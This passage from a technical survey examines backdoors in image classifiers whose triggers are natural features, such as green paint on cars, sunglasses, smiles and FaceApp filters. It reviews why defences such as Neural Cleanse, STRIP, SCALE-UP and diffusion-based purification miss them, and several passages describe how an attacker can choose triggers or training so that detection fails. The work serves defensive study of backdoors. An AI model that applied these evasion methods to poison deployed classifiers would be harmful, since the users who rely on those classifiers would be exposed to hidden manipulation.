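A facial expression is a clearer case of a semantic trigger, because nobody adds anything to the face. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) planted backdoors in eight face recognisers, each of which distinguished ten people. In four, the trigger was a natural expression: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. In the other four, it was a filter from the FaceApp photo editor that made the person look older or younger, or added make-up or a smile.

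Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target in seven of the eight models. The exception was the model whose trigger was arched eyebrows. Picking one of the ten people at random would be about as accurate.

The filter and expression triggers test different assumptions. The filters changed between 78% and 88% of the image, in a different way for each face, and the backdoor worked on only one person. A defense could fail on these models because of the trigger's size, its changing pixels or its restriction to one person. The expression triggers worked on all ten people and involved only part of the face, so they come closer than any other experiment here to testing whether a fixed pattern can substitute for a trigger whose pixels vary.

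But the backdoors were weak. With a third of the training images poisoned, the expressions had success rates of 30–70%, each measured on ten photographs. With half poisoned, the rates rose to 60–90%. Neural Cleanse may have missed some of these backdoors because the networks had barely learned them.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested the pattern that Neural Cleanse found for the true target. It worked 0% of the time for the natural smile and all four filters, 10% for the eyebrows and the open mouth, and 50% for the narrowed eyes. They conclude that the search itself fails, not only the outlier test. But a working search should find some pattern for any label, if necessary by covering most of the face, so the 0% rates suggest that the optimisation had not converged on these networks. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against trigger inversion in general than the count of seven out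 of eight implies.

### Fourteen semantic backdoors

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained 14 classifiers with a semantic backdoor and 7 without, using six image datasets. They planted each backdoor by relabelling alone, and the backdoors worked on 97.2% of triggered images on average.

Neural Cleanse classified 13 of the 14 backdoored models as clean. In the remaining one, which labels cars in front of a striped wall as trucks, it flagged class 3, which is "cat" in the standard CIFAR-10 numbering. It also flagged three of the seven clean models. Two of these were CIFAR-10 models, and it flagged class 3 in both. The single alarm on a backdoored model was therefore probably caused by a natural pattern for cats, not by the striped wall.

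All 14 backdoors had a single victim class, so these results alone don't show whether Neural Cleanse failed because the triggers were semantic or because each worked on only one class. K-Arm helps separate these explanations because it can search each pair of classes. The table shows K-Arm's results with class names in place of numbers, based on the standard label order in each dataset. Arrows point from victim to target.

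| Images | Planted backdoors | K-Arm on the two backdoored models | K-Arm on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | green car → frog; car by striped wall → truck | clean; clean | clean |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | the same two | clean; clean | clean |
| Traffic signs | turn left, dark background → 20 km/h limit; keep left, dark background → end of speed limit | no passing → end of no passing; "end of no passing" alone | 50 km/h limit → 60 km/h limit |
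| Clothing | striped T-shirt → pullover; plaid shirt → coat | clean; T-shirt → shirt | clean |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 8 on blue → 3; 2 on black → 3 | clean; clean | clean |
| Hand signs for letters | A in good light → E; Z in poor light → L | M → N; M → N | G → H |
| Caltech101 objects | black-and-white brain → Garfield; kangaroo on grass → "face easy" | face → "face easy"; face → "face easy" | face → "face easy" |

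K-Arm identified none of the planted victim-target pairs. It flagged half of the backdoored models and three of the seven clean ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a backdoor. It once named the right target with the wrong victim, in the kangaroo case, but it reported the same pair for the clean Caltech101 model.

Every pair K-Arm wrongly named consists of two classes that look alike, such as two speed limits, a T-shirt and a shirt, or Caltech101's two categories of face photographs. K-Arm's comparison of the two directions is meant to discard such pairs, but it didn't do so here.

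Searching pair by pair, then, was not enough to find these backdoors, which counts against the explanation that Neural Cleanse failed only because each backdoor had a single victim class. The result doesn't settle whether the triggers' size or their changing pixels mattered more, since most of them, such as a dark background or poor light, are both large and variable. K-Arm's developers also tuned its threshold and shortcuts on TrojAI models with patches, and those settings may not suit small photographs of cars. A patch that works only on cars, planted in the same networks and scanned with the same settings, would show how much of the failure comes from K-Arm itself.

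The backdoors do leave traces in these networks, because a detector that Sun and colleagues designed for the purpose named all 14 pairs correctly.

### Patches that escape as well

Trigger inversion also misses some ordinary patches, which might suggest that natural content has little to do with the problem. Wang and colleagues themselves showed that a large enough white square escapes detection. An attacker can also keep the patch small and poison fewer images. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) report in *Pick your Poison* that poisoning fewer images makes a backdoor harder to detect. They add that Neural Cleanse easily gets stuck on patterns that exploit the network's general sensitivity to small changes, so it misses the planted trigger. In their experiments, this happened more often with smaller models.

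The small number of poisoned images could explain some of the results on semantic triggers. In the running example, only about 0.06% of the training images are poisoned, and a white square in so few images might be hard to find too. But a low poisoning rate can't explain the results on worn objects, where a quarter of the training images carried the trigger and Neural Cleanse still missed most of the backdoors.

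The search fails because of the trigger's size, its variation and its restricted set of victims, and the objection is right that natural content is not the cause. An attacker can give a patch any of these properties, but doing so has drawbacks. A square that covers a fifth of the picture is easy to notice, and a patch that appears in few training images produces a backdoor that, according to Lukas and Kerschbaum, a defender can remove with little loss of accuracy. With green cars, the attacker gets the variation and the single victim by choosing which photographs to relabel.

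### Substitutes for the trigger

A stronger objection is that inversion only needs to find a change that activates the same backdoor, which seems to be how Tao and colleagues detected the warps. A small pattern that looks nothing like green paint might have the same effect on the network.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives a general argument that such substitutes should exist. It compares a backdoor to a hash function, which maps many inputs to the same output. The network compresses an image into a much shorter list of internal activations, so many different pixel changes can produce the same shift in those activations. Other changes should therefore "collide" with the trigger by producing the same shift it does. The paper concludes that detection is easier than researchers had assumed.

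To find these substitutes, the researchers first apply the original trigger to clean images. They average the network's activations with and without it, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$ in feature space. They then adjust each image to increase

$$J(x) = -\,\ell\big(f(x),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \beta\,\langle \varphi(x),\, d\rangle$$

where $\varphi(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$. The first term rewards the target label. The second rewards activations that lie further along $d$, with $\beta$ setting how much this counts. No colour value may change by more than about an eighth of its range. On CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor, the adjusted images received the target label in 92–100% of cases.

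This shows that a backdoor can be activated in more than one way, but trigger inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse and K-Arm need a single change that works on many images and is also unusually small. The paper computes a separate change for each image and leaves the search for a universal one to future work.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers changed images just enough to make a backdoored model misclassify them, without aiming for a particular label. The target class was among the least common results. In the model with a warp trigger, only about 1% of images were classified as the target. The researchers infer that the backdoor region is not close to most images, whereas Neural Cleanse relies on the target class being unusually easy to reach.

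None of the four backdoors was semantic. Two used a fixed pattern, one used a warp, and one used a pattern that a generator network computes for each image. Each trigger was therefore a function that the researchers could apply to any clean photograph, and their argument that substitutes exist starts from such a function. A similar argument may well hold for green cars, since the network must represent "green car" somehow, and other inputs could produce similar activations. The closest test is the 14 models from Sun and colleagues, where neither Neural Cleanse nor K-Arm found a usable substitute. Sun and colleagues didn't try the optimiser that had detected the warps, so a better search might still succeed. But a defender who wanted to guide that search with the direction $d$ would need photographs of green cars to compute it.

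## Detecting triggered images by perturbing them

A defender who checks images as they arrive can test the green car itself. One family of defences perturbs each image and checks whether the label changes. If another picture half covers a photograph of a ship, a classifier will often change its label. But if a white square makes the classifier label every image "frog", the label should stay "frog" as long as the square remains recognisable. These defences therefore treat an image as suspicious when its label is unusually hard to change.

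### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb an image by blending it with others. For each incoming image $x$, the defender takes these steps:

1. Pick $N$ clean images at random from a held-out set. Most of the experiments used 100.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of $x$, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the classifier on every blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
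4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities and average the results.
5. Flag $x$ if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how undecided the classifier is. With $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that blend $n$ belongs to class $i$, the average is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

It is 0 bits when the classifier always puts all its probability on one class. With four classes it can't exceed 2 bits.

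A hypothetical classifier has the classes frog, car, ship and dog. When it is given a car with a white square on it, the square remains effective in the blends. A typical blend gets the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which have an entropy of about 0.24 bits. When it is given a green car, the green fades in the blends, and a typical blend gets 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of about 1.85 bits.

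The defender has no triggered images to set the threshold with, so Gao and colleagues use clean ones. They assume the entropies of clean images follow a bell curve and choose what share of clean images to reject. If clean images in the example average 1.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.2, rejecting 1% of them puts the threshold at about 1.13 bits. STRIP then flags the car with the square and accepts the green car.

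Gao and colleagues motivate STRIP by how much the label varies from blend to blend, but the formula measures how uncertain the classifier is about each blend. If the classifier is 97% sure that one blend is a ship and 97% sure that the next is a dog, the label has changed, yet each blend has an entropy of only 0.24 bits. STRIP thus depends on clean images producing blends that the classifier finds ambiguous, which they usually do.

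STRIP detects patch triggers very well. With two different patches on CIFAR-10, a threshold that rejected 0.5% of clean images let none of the 2,000 triggered images through. The worst result for an ordinary patch was on handwritten digits with a small square, where 1.85% of triggered images got through at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images. STRIP also perfectly separated clean images from images covered entirely by a "Hello Kitty" picture at 70% transparency, although the gap was narrow (the highest entropy for a triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035). Large triggers defeat Neural Cleanse, but these results show that size alone does not defeat STRIP.

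### SCALE-UP

STRIP needs the classifier's probabilities, and many online services return only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, a different team from the one behind TABOR, get by with labels alone. They multiply all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same:

$$SPC(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[\,C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\,\big]$$

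Here $C(x)$ is the label of $x$, $S$ is the set of multipliers, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. If four of the five brightened copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. The defender flags images that score above a threshold.

Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened. A defender who has some clean images of each class (100 in the experiments) can correct for this by comparing, for example, the score of an image labelled "frog" with the scores of clean frog images.

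The table shows how well both methods separated triggered from clean images on CIFAR-10. The SCALE-UP results are for the version that needs no clean images. Each number is an area under the ROC curve, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch whose position and appearance vary | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Patch that works on one source class only | 0.617 | 0.971 |
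| Warp | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Faint pattern computed separately for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

None of these triggers is semantic. Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but the theorem covers only triggers made of a mask and a pattern, the same form that Neural Cleanse searches for. It also treats the network as a simpler kind of model and applies as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones, whereas the running example has only a few dozen poisoned images.

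SCALE-UP requires the classifier to have overfitted the poisoned images, and its detection may get much worse when the attack success rate is low. It can also fail on simple tasks such as digits and traffic signs, possibly because networks overfit the clean images too. An attacker who controls the training procedure can defeat it by teaching the network to give brightened triggered images their true labels, which lowered the score to 0.467. But a little random noise disabled that backdoor, so a defender can easily counter the attack.

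### When the trigger fades with the picture

Both methods assume that the trigger survives perturbation better than the content around it. STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any image, because every blend contains a second picture. Gao and colleagues explicitly set out to turn this property, the attacker's main strength, into a weakness.

A green car fits the first assumption poorly because the trigger is part of the image's content. Blending a green door with red, green and blue values of (30, 160, 30) equally with a red door at (200, 30, 30) gives (115, 95, 30), which is brown. Blending it equally with pale sky at (180, 210, 240) gives (105, 185, 135), a washed-out turquoise green. The paint's colour therefore changes with the other photograph, whose contents also overlap the car's outline.

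A white square also loses contrast in a blend, but it keeps its shape and position. Because the network was trained on poisoned images of many classes, it has also learned to ignore everything around the square, including whatever the blend adds there. Training on poisoned images of green cars did not teach it to ignore what surrounds the trigger.

Brightening affects the same door differently. Multiplying by 3 gives (90, 255, 90), a lighter green, and multiplying by 7 gives (210, 255, 210), which is nearly white. From 9 upwards, the door is completely white. A white square stays white at every step. Paint with no red or blue, such as (0, 60, 0), would only become a brighter green, so SCALE-UP might detect some green cars and miss others depending on the shade.

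### When blending hides the victim class

If the network has learned "green car means frog", a blended image must look both green and like a car to trigger the rule. Blending the photograph with a ship makes the car harder to recognise, and the rule stops applying once the network no longer detects a car. A white-square trigger that works only on cars would fail in the same way, however clearly the square showed through.

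Gao and colleagues tested a milder version of this on CIFAR-10. Their patch had a success rate of 98.2% on seven of the ten classes, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered images still differed from those of clean images, and the researchers think a defender who already had some triggered examples could use this difference. They conclude that STRIP appears to be ineffective without such examples. In their test, about seven in ten blends used a second picture from a class on which the patch worked, whereas only one in ten would for a green car.

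The comparison by Guo and colleagues shows that STRIP can be defeated either by a trigger that works only on one source class or by one that blending disrupts. The source-specific patch is as visible as any other patch, yet STRIP's score fell from 0.989 to 0.617. The warp isn't tied to a source class, but blending disrupts it, and STRIP did no better than guessing. SCALE-UP still detected the source-specific patch, probably because brightening adds no second object and leaves the original object in view. Whether SCALE-UP detects a green-car trigger should therefore depend less on the trigger's single victim class than on how brightening changes the paint.

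An attacker can also combine a patch with natural content. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, 2023) planted backdoors that need both a trigger and an "innocuous feature", which is irrelevant to the classifier's task. For example, a face recogniser misidentifies anyone who smiles while wearing sunglasses, but not someone who wears them with a straight face. In most of their experiments, the trigger was a plain white square in a fixed position, the easiest kind to detect. They report that eleven defences, including STRIP, failed. They attribute this to the defences' assumption that a trigger works on every image of a class. One likely reason STRIP failed is that blending leaves the square visible but obscures the smile.

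### Worn objects

Wenger and colleagues ran STRIP on their face recognisers, using worn objects as triggers. They set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images, so flagging images at random at the same rate would catch 5% of the triggered ones. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten target people.

| Trigger | Triggered images that STRIP caught |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 41% ± 24 |
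| White tape | 39% ± 17 |
| Bandana | 39% ± 18 |
| Dot stickers | 34% ± 14 |
| Tattoo, filled-in | 21% ± 12 |
| Tattoo, outline | 11% ± 7 |

STRIP does better than chance but misses most of the triggered images. Wenger and colleagues explain that the objects are less visible after blending than high-contrast digital patterns, so the classifier spreads its predictions over several people, as it does for a clean photograph. As with Neural Cleanse, a restriction to one victim class can't explain the failure.

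STRIP did best on sunglasses, with the bandana close behind, whereas Neural Cleanse did best on dot stickers. Larger objects probably remain more visible when images are blended, while the thin lines of a tattoo disappear. The standard deviations are too large to rank the top four triggers confidently.

Even the best of these rates would be hard to use in practice. If 100 of every 100,000 submitted photographs showed someone wearing the sunglasses, STRIP would catch 41 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

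### Facial expressions and filters

Sarkar and colleagues used a stricter threshold that rejects 1% of clean images. STRIP caught none of the images with a natural smile or any of the four FaceApp filters. It caught 20% of the images with arched eyebrows, 20% of those with narrowed eyes and 30% of those with a slightly open mouth.

Each expression had ten test photographs, so 20% means two, and some of the ten probably didn't activate these weak backdoors. An image that doesn't activate the backdoor behaves like any clean image, so no method of this kind could flag it. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of weaker backdoors by reporting separate results for images that received the target label. The filters worked on only one person, so STRIP could have failed on them because the blend changed the filter's effect or because it hid the person.

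The smile is the most informative case because STRIP detected none of the ten photographs, even though the smile backdoor was the most reliable of the four. Such a small sample is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the low detection rates for worn objects.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing also disturbs the image, but it aims to correct the label instead of raising an alarm. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent label:

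$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, usually drawn from a bell curve for each pixel value. The method was designed to protect classifiers against small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. To work against a backdoor, the noise has to disable the trigger while leaving the rest of the image recognisable, which is the opposite of what STRIP requires.

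Sun and colleagues applied it to their 14 models with semantic backdoors. The attack success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average and by 21 points at most. It didn't change on six, including both models with the green-car backdoor.

Noise has little effect on a large area of colour. If each pixel value shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30, the average over 400 green pixels shifts by only about 30/√400, or 1.5. Noise should disrupt fine patterns more, and the largest drop was for the plaid shirt. But smoothing also reduced that model's accuracy on clean images by 14 points, so the noise was damaging the clothes as well as the trigger. The striped wall fits the explanation less well, because its success rate fell by 17 points in the smaller network and hardly at all in the larger one. Sun and colleagues' success rates for this trigger change in steps of about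 one sixth, so the 17 points may come from a single photograph.

Sarkar and colleagues tried a related method that also takes a majority vote over noisy copies. They first used the triggered images to find the noise level that restored the correct label to the most of them. When the triggers were natural expressions, no noise level corrected more than 20% of the images, and accuracy on clean faces fell to between 22% and 26%. When the trigger was the filter that makes people look younger, noise corrected every image, possibly because it restores some of the skin texture that the filter smooths away. But accuracy on clean faces fell to 54%, which makes the defence unusable.

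Noise can't easily reveal the green-car trigger either. A detector needs a disturbance that changes the labels of clean images but not those of triggered images. In the green-car models, smoothing lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so nearly all clean images kept their labels too. Stronger noise might separate the two, but when Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with noise in SCALE-UP, they found it less useful. On CIFAR-10, noise still scored 0.94 and 0.98 at detecting patches, but only 0.50 on warps.

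### Triggers strong enough to persist

Some semantic triggers may be prominent enough for this kind of test. Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed their test photographs and added noise to them to imitate the faults of real cameras. With sunglasses and bandanas, the attack success rate stayed high under several distortions that visibly lowered the accuracy on clean faces. A defender who blurred each photograph and flagged those whose labels didn't change might therefore catch more of the photographs with sunglasses than STRIP did, though Wenger and colleagues didn't test this. For some of the smaller objects, accuracy and attack success fell together, so such a detector would have little to distinguish triggered photographs from clean ones.

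STRIP would be more likely to detect a water trigger than a green-paint trigger. Water can appear with many classes, so blending in a second picture may not disable the backdoor, and it often fills much of the photograph. A heavily poisoned training set would also help the defender, because the network would rely more strongly on the trigger. But the attacker chooses both the trigger and the amount of poisoning, and an attacker who expects STRIP can choose a rare feature of a single class, as in the green-car attack.

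## Removing triggers by purifying the image

In input purification, the defender alters every image before classification to remove any trigger, so that the classifier returns the true label. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor or whether a particular image carries a trigger. Purification is meant for cases where an alarm is little use, such as a self-driving car that has to react to a traffic sign at once.

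Restricting the trigger to one victim class, which weakened Neural Cleanse and STRIP, should do little to weaken purification, because a trigger that has been removed cannot affect any class. If purification fails on green cars, the likely reason is that the trigger is the car's own paint.

### Cutting out a region and repainting it

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, proposed removing the part of the image that contributes most to the label. The procedure has four steps:

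1. Run the classifier and note the label $c$.
2. Calculate a Grad-CAM heat map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to $c$.
3. Replace every part whose heat exceeds a threshold with plain grey.
4. Repaint the grey area with a generative network and classify the result.

The heat map comes from the classifier's last convolutional layer, which turns the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values where the image contains some feature, such as an edge or a wheel. With $a_i^{kl}$ for the value of map $i$ at position $(k,l)$, $y^c$ for the raw score of label $c$, and $Z$ for the number of positions, Grad-CAM computes

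$$w_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, a_i\Big)$$

The weight $w_i$ measures how much the score would rise if the values in map $i$ increased. The heat map $M$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with ReLU setting negative totals to zero. If a white square makes the classifier label a ship as a frog, the maps that respond to the square have large weights, so the heat concentrates on the square.

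Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task, so that it removes as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. The repainting network learns from unlabelled photographs with grey boxes in random places. Two further networks are trained to distinguish its output from real photographs, one using the whole image and the other only the filled area. Without repainting, the holes can lower accuracy by up to 10%.

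All the backdoors in the table had a success rate of 100% before purification.

| Images | Trigger | Attack success after Februus | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower | 0.25% | 90.79%, 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | Post-it note | 0.00% | 96.78%, 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | Flower | 0.12% | 97.04%, 95.60% |
| Faces | Flag or tattoo | 0.00% | 91.86%, 91.79% |

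The triggers look like everyday objects, but the researchers stamped them onto the images digitally, so each has a function $F$, as the white square does.

Another test used a backdoor meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people in a face recogniser. Februus reduced its success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%. This result is worse than in the table, but it supports the idea that purification can cope with source-specific backdoors.

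### Rebuilding the image from fragments

*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BDMAE, which needs only the classifier's output labels, whereas Februus needs its gradients. (This is not the Sun whose team planted the 14 semantic backdoors.) BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct photographs from a few visible pieces.

BDMAE divides the image into a 14×14 grid of squares, hides a random 75% of them and has the autoencoder fill them in. It repeats this many times with different squares hidden, then gives each square two scores. One is high if the reconstruction there differs from the original, and the other is high if hiding the square tends to change the classifier's label. BDMAE then refines the scores by testing groups of neighbouring squares, because most triggers are connected shapes, and replaces the most suspicious squares with their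 reconstructions. It raises its thresholds until they select at most a quarter of the image, since Sun, Pang and colleagues assume that a trigger doesn't dominate the image.

On CIFAR-10 with several kinds of patch, purification raised the classifier's accuracy on triggered images from 0.9% to 91.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell much more on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 82.3% to 69.5%, probably because telling a hundred classes apart depends more on details that the autoencoder gets slightly wrong.

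### Adding noise and taking it away again

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, can regenerate the whole picture. A defender first mixes the incoming image $x_0$ with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an array of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, one for each colour value, and $t$ is the number of noising steps. The small number $\beta_i$ sets the amount of noise added at step $i$. At $t=0$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 1 and the image is unchanged. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 and noise gradually replaces the image.

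The diffusion model then works backwards. It predicts the noise in $x_t$, which gives an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the predicted noise. The model moves one step towards this estimate, adds a little fresh noise and predicts again, until no noise is left. Because it learned from ordinary photographs, the result tends to look like one.

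Choosing $t$ is difficult because too little noise leaves the trigger in place, and too much destroys the object the classifier should recognise. Sun, Pang and colleagues tried DiffPure, a diffusion method designed to remove imperceptible perturbations, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. About 16% of the triggered images still received the target label afterwards, compared with less than 1% for BDMAE. They also found that regenerating faces lowered accuracy, since face recognition relies on fine details.

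*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) first adds a little noise to the whole image and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which is enough to destroy faint triggers. A conspicuous patch survives, but its restored version differs noticeably from the original. SampDetox therefore compares the two images pixel by pixel, adds strong noise only where they differ, and denoises again.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, damage the image by blurring it and use a diffusion model to restore the detail. Let $A$ be a linear operation, such as averaging blocks of pixels, and $A^\dagger$ an operation that scales the result back up. Any image $x$ then splits into two parts:

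$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x$$

The first part is what survives the blurring, and the second is the detail the blurring removes. Their method, ZIP, takes the first part from the incoming image and generates the second with the diffusion model. If the attacker has added a trigger $p$, the first part also contains $A^\dagger A p$, the blurred remains of the trigger. The defender can't subtract this because $p$ is unknown. Shi and colleagues leave the term out, partly because they expect it to be negligible.

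### The trigger as a foreign object

All these methods assume that the trigger is foreign to the image and that a defender can remove it without changing whatever determines the true label. Sun, Pang and colleagues assume that triggers are "irrelevant to the content", so a reconstruction is unlikely to contain them. Yang and colleagues assume that the diffusion model's training data contained no information about triggers. Shi and colleagues expect the model to keep faces, cars and buildings, and to drop mosaic patches and coloured noise because these were rare or absent in its training data.

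A green car belongs in the first group, because a photograph of one is plausible and the paint is part of the object the classifier should recognise.

Shi and colleagues count purification as successful when the classifier gives the purified image the same label as the original clean image. For a patch, this means undoing $F$. The photograph of the green car has no original clean version, so a purifier would have to invent a picture of a car that was never in the scene.

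### What happens to the green car

With Februus, the heat map is likely to cover much of the car's body, since the backdoor depends on both the paint and the car. Cutting out one door leaves green metal around the hole, and the repainting network is trained to match the filled area to its surroundings, so it will probably paint another green door. Cutting out the whole body might disable the backdoor, but the classifier would have little of the car left to recognise. The 2% limit on lost accuracy also discourages thresholds that would remove so much of every main object.

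BDMAE leaves about 49 of its 196 squares visible in each round. If the car fills 40% of the picture, about 20 of the visible squares show parts of the car. These are enough for the autoencoder to fill in the rest of the car in green. The reconstruction resembles the original and the label stays "frog", so neither score identifies the paint as the trigger.

A diffusion model must add a great deal of noise to erase the colour. If colour values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the green paint (30, 160, 30) becomes roughly (−0.76, 0.25, −0.76), with a gap of 1.02 between its green and red values. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the formula shrinks the gap to 0.72 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, which makes a single pixel's colour hard to identify. But, as with randomised smoothing, averaging over 400 painted pixels reduces the noise, in this case to about 0.035, a twentieth of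 the gap.

Hiding the paint would take an $\bar\alpha_t$ of around 0.01, where the gap is 0.10 and the averaged noise is 0.05. A wheel that covers 20 pixels would disappear long before the paint colour, at a much lower noise level, because averaging over so few pixels removes much less of the noise. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the averaged noise over the wheel is 0.22, more than twice the contrast that would remain if the wheel had originally stood out as clearly as the paint.

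Yang and colleagues prove that each noising step brings the distributions of a triggered image and its clean version closer together, or at least no further apart. The same holds for any two images, such as a photo of a car and one of a frog, so the theorem doesn't show that the trigger will disappear before the rest of the image's content.

The rarity of green cars is a better argument for the purifier, but it applies only when the noise hides the car's colour. In the running example, only about 30 of the 5,000 cars in the training set are green, so a diffusion model that had to guess the colour would usually choose a different one. At moderate noise levels, the colour can still be determined from the noisy image, so the model doesn't have to guess.

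### When purification removes colour

ZIP's blurring doesn't remove the colour change either. In the earlier example, repainting the red door green changes each of its pixels by −170 in red and +130 in green. Averaging a block of pixels inside the door leaves the same change. So the term that Shi and colleagues drop as negligible is as large as the original colour change.

But ZIP also turns the image grey, according to *BDFirewall* (2025), a later purification paper. If the grey value is the plain average of the three colour values, the green paint becomes 73, and so does a dark red with values of (160, 30, 30). A diffusion model given only the grey picture couldn't recover the car's original colour. It would probably use a common one, and the backdoor wouldn't fire. If the blurred colour picture also guides the restoration, however, the green comes back.

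Colour may thus be one of the easier natural triggers to remove, provided the defender happens to convert images to greyscale. This conversion does not remove a smile or a striped wall, and it makes classification harder wherever colour is informative, as on traffic signs. *BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same global treatment to all triggers.

The case against diffusion purification on natural attributes is based on these arguments rather than a direct test. The closest data come from the study that led to SampDetox, which covered ten attacks, none with a natural attribute as the trigger. Yang and colleagues applied each attack to 200 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much noise it took to break the trigger. Weak noise broke the faint triggers, and those that survived it were visible enough to locate.

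A green car fits neither group, because its colour withstands noise but comparing the image with its restored version doesn't reveal it, so SampDetox's second stage would have nowhere to add the strong noise.

### Blur, compression and noise

Tests of plain image degradation show a tradeoff between removing triggers and preserving accuracy. Sun, Pang and colleagues used patches as triggers and found that strong blurring reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.3% to 63.6%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but the attack still worked 60.9% of the time, down from 89.2%.

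For purification to work, attack success has to fall well before accuracy does. Wenger and colleagues found in distortion tests that this often doesn't happen when the trigger is a pair of sunglasses or a bandana. The distortions, applied to 224×224-pixel photographs, were Gaussian blur with a kernel up to 40 pixels wide, increasingly heavy JPEG compression, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale.

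These tests had no restoration step. A diffusion model might recover much of the lost accuracy, but people in sunglasses are common in photographs, so it could well restore the sunglasses too.

*Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a trigger designed to survive such distortions. A language model suggests an object that would look natural in the dataset, and an image-editing model inserts it into each photograph, varying its shape and position. The triggers were a red flower or a harness in pictures of dogs, and nuts or a strawberry in pictures of food. Because the attacker adds them by editing, they aren't semantic in the strict sense.

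With 5% of the training images poisoned, the four triggers worked 87–95% of the time on one standard network. They remained effective under blur, compression and noise, which affected the faint comparison triggers more. The researchers also printed three triggered images per class and photographed the prints. The red flower still worked in 95% of the photographs and the strawberry in 80%, whereas an ordinary patch worked in 2% and 10%. Each of the photograph rates comes from a few dozen pictures at most.

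Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested seven defences, all of which change the model or its training rather than purify the input. For the red flower trigger, the defences reduced attack success from 95% to between 87% and 5%. The defence that reached 5% also lowered accuracy from 88% to 59%. Retraining can therefore weaken such a backdoor, but we can't tell from these results whether Februus or a diffusion model could remove the flower.

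### Where the heat map points

Februus should work better on a flower or a pair of sunglasses than on green paint, because the object occupies one connected area and a dog is still recognizable without it. Februus did remove flowers and facial tattoos that the researchers had stamped onto images. Its success on real objects depends on whether the heat map highlights them.

Wenger and colleagues used a similar heat map to find out why earrings made a poor trigger. In the model with the earring backdoor, the map highlighted mainly the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. Februus would therefore have cut out parts of the face. The earring backdoor was their weakest, though, and a model that relies more on its trigger should produce a more useful map.

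Chen reports a similar problem with the imperceptible trigger described earlier. The heat maps highlighted the main object in both triggered and clean images, and Chen concludes that the attack resists Februus. But he shows only heat maps, not the attack's success rate after cutting and repainting. Those steps might still disturb a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The result shows that a backdoor can work without producing a separate hot spot, but it is otherwise weak evidence about green cars, because Chen's trigger isn't visible content.

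### Asking an editing model to neutralise the trigger

Modern image editors can repaint a car or remove someone's glasses while leaving the rest of the picture largely intact. A defender could use one to make such changes, which the repainting network and the diffusion model are not designed to make. If the editor turned every car grey, the green-car backdoor would never fire.

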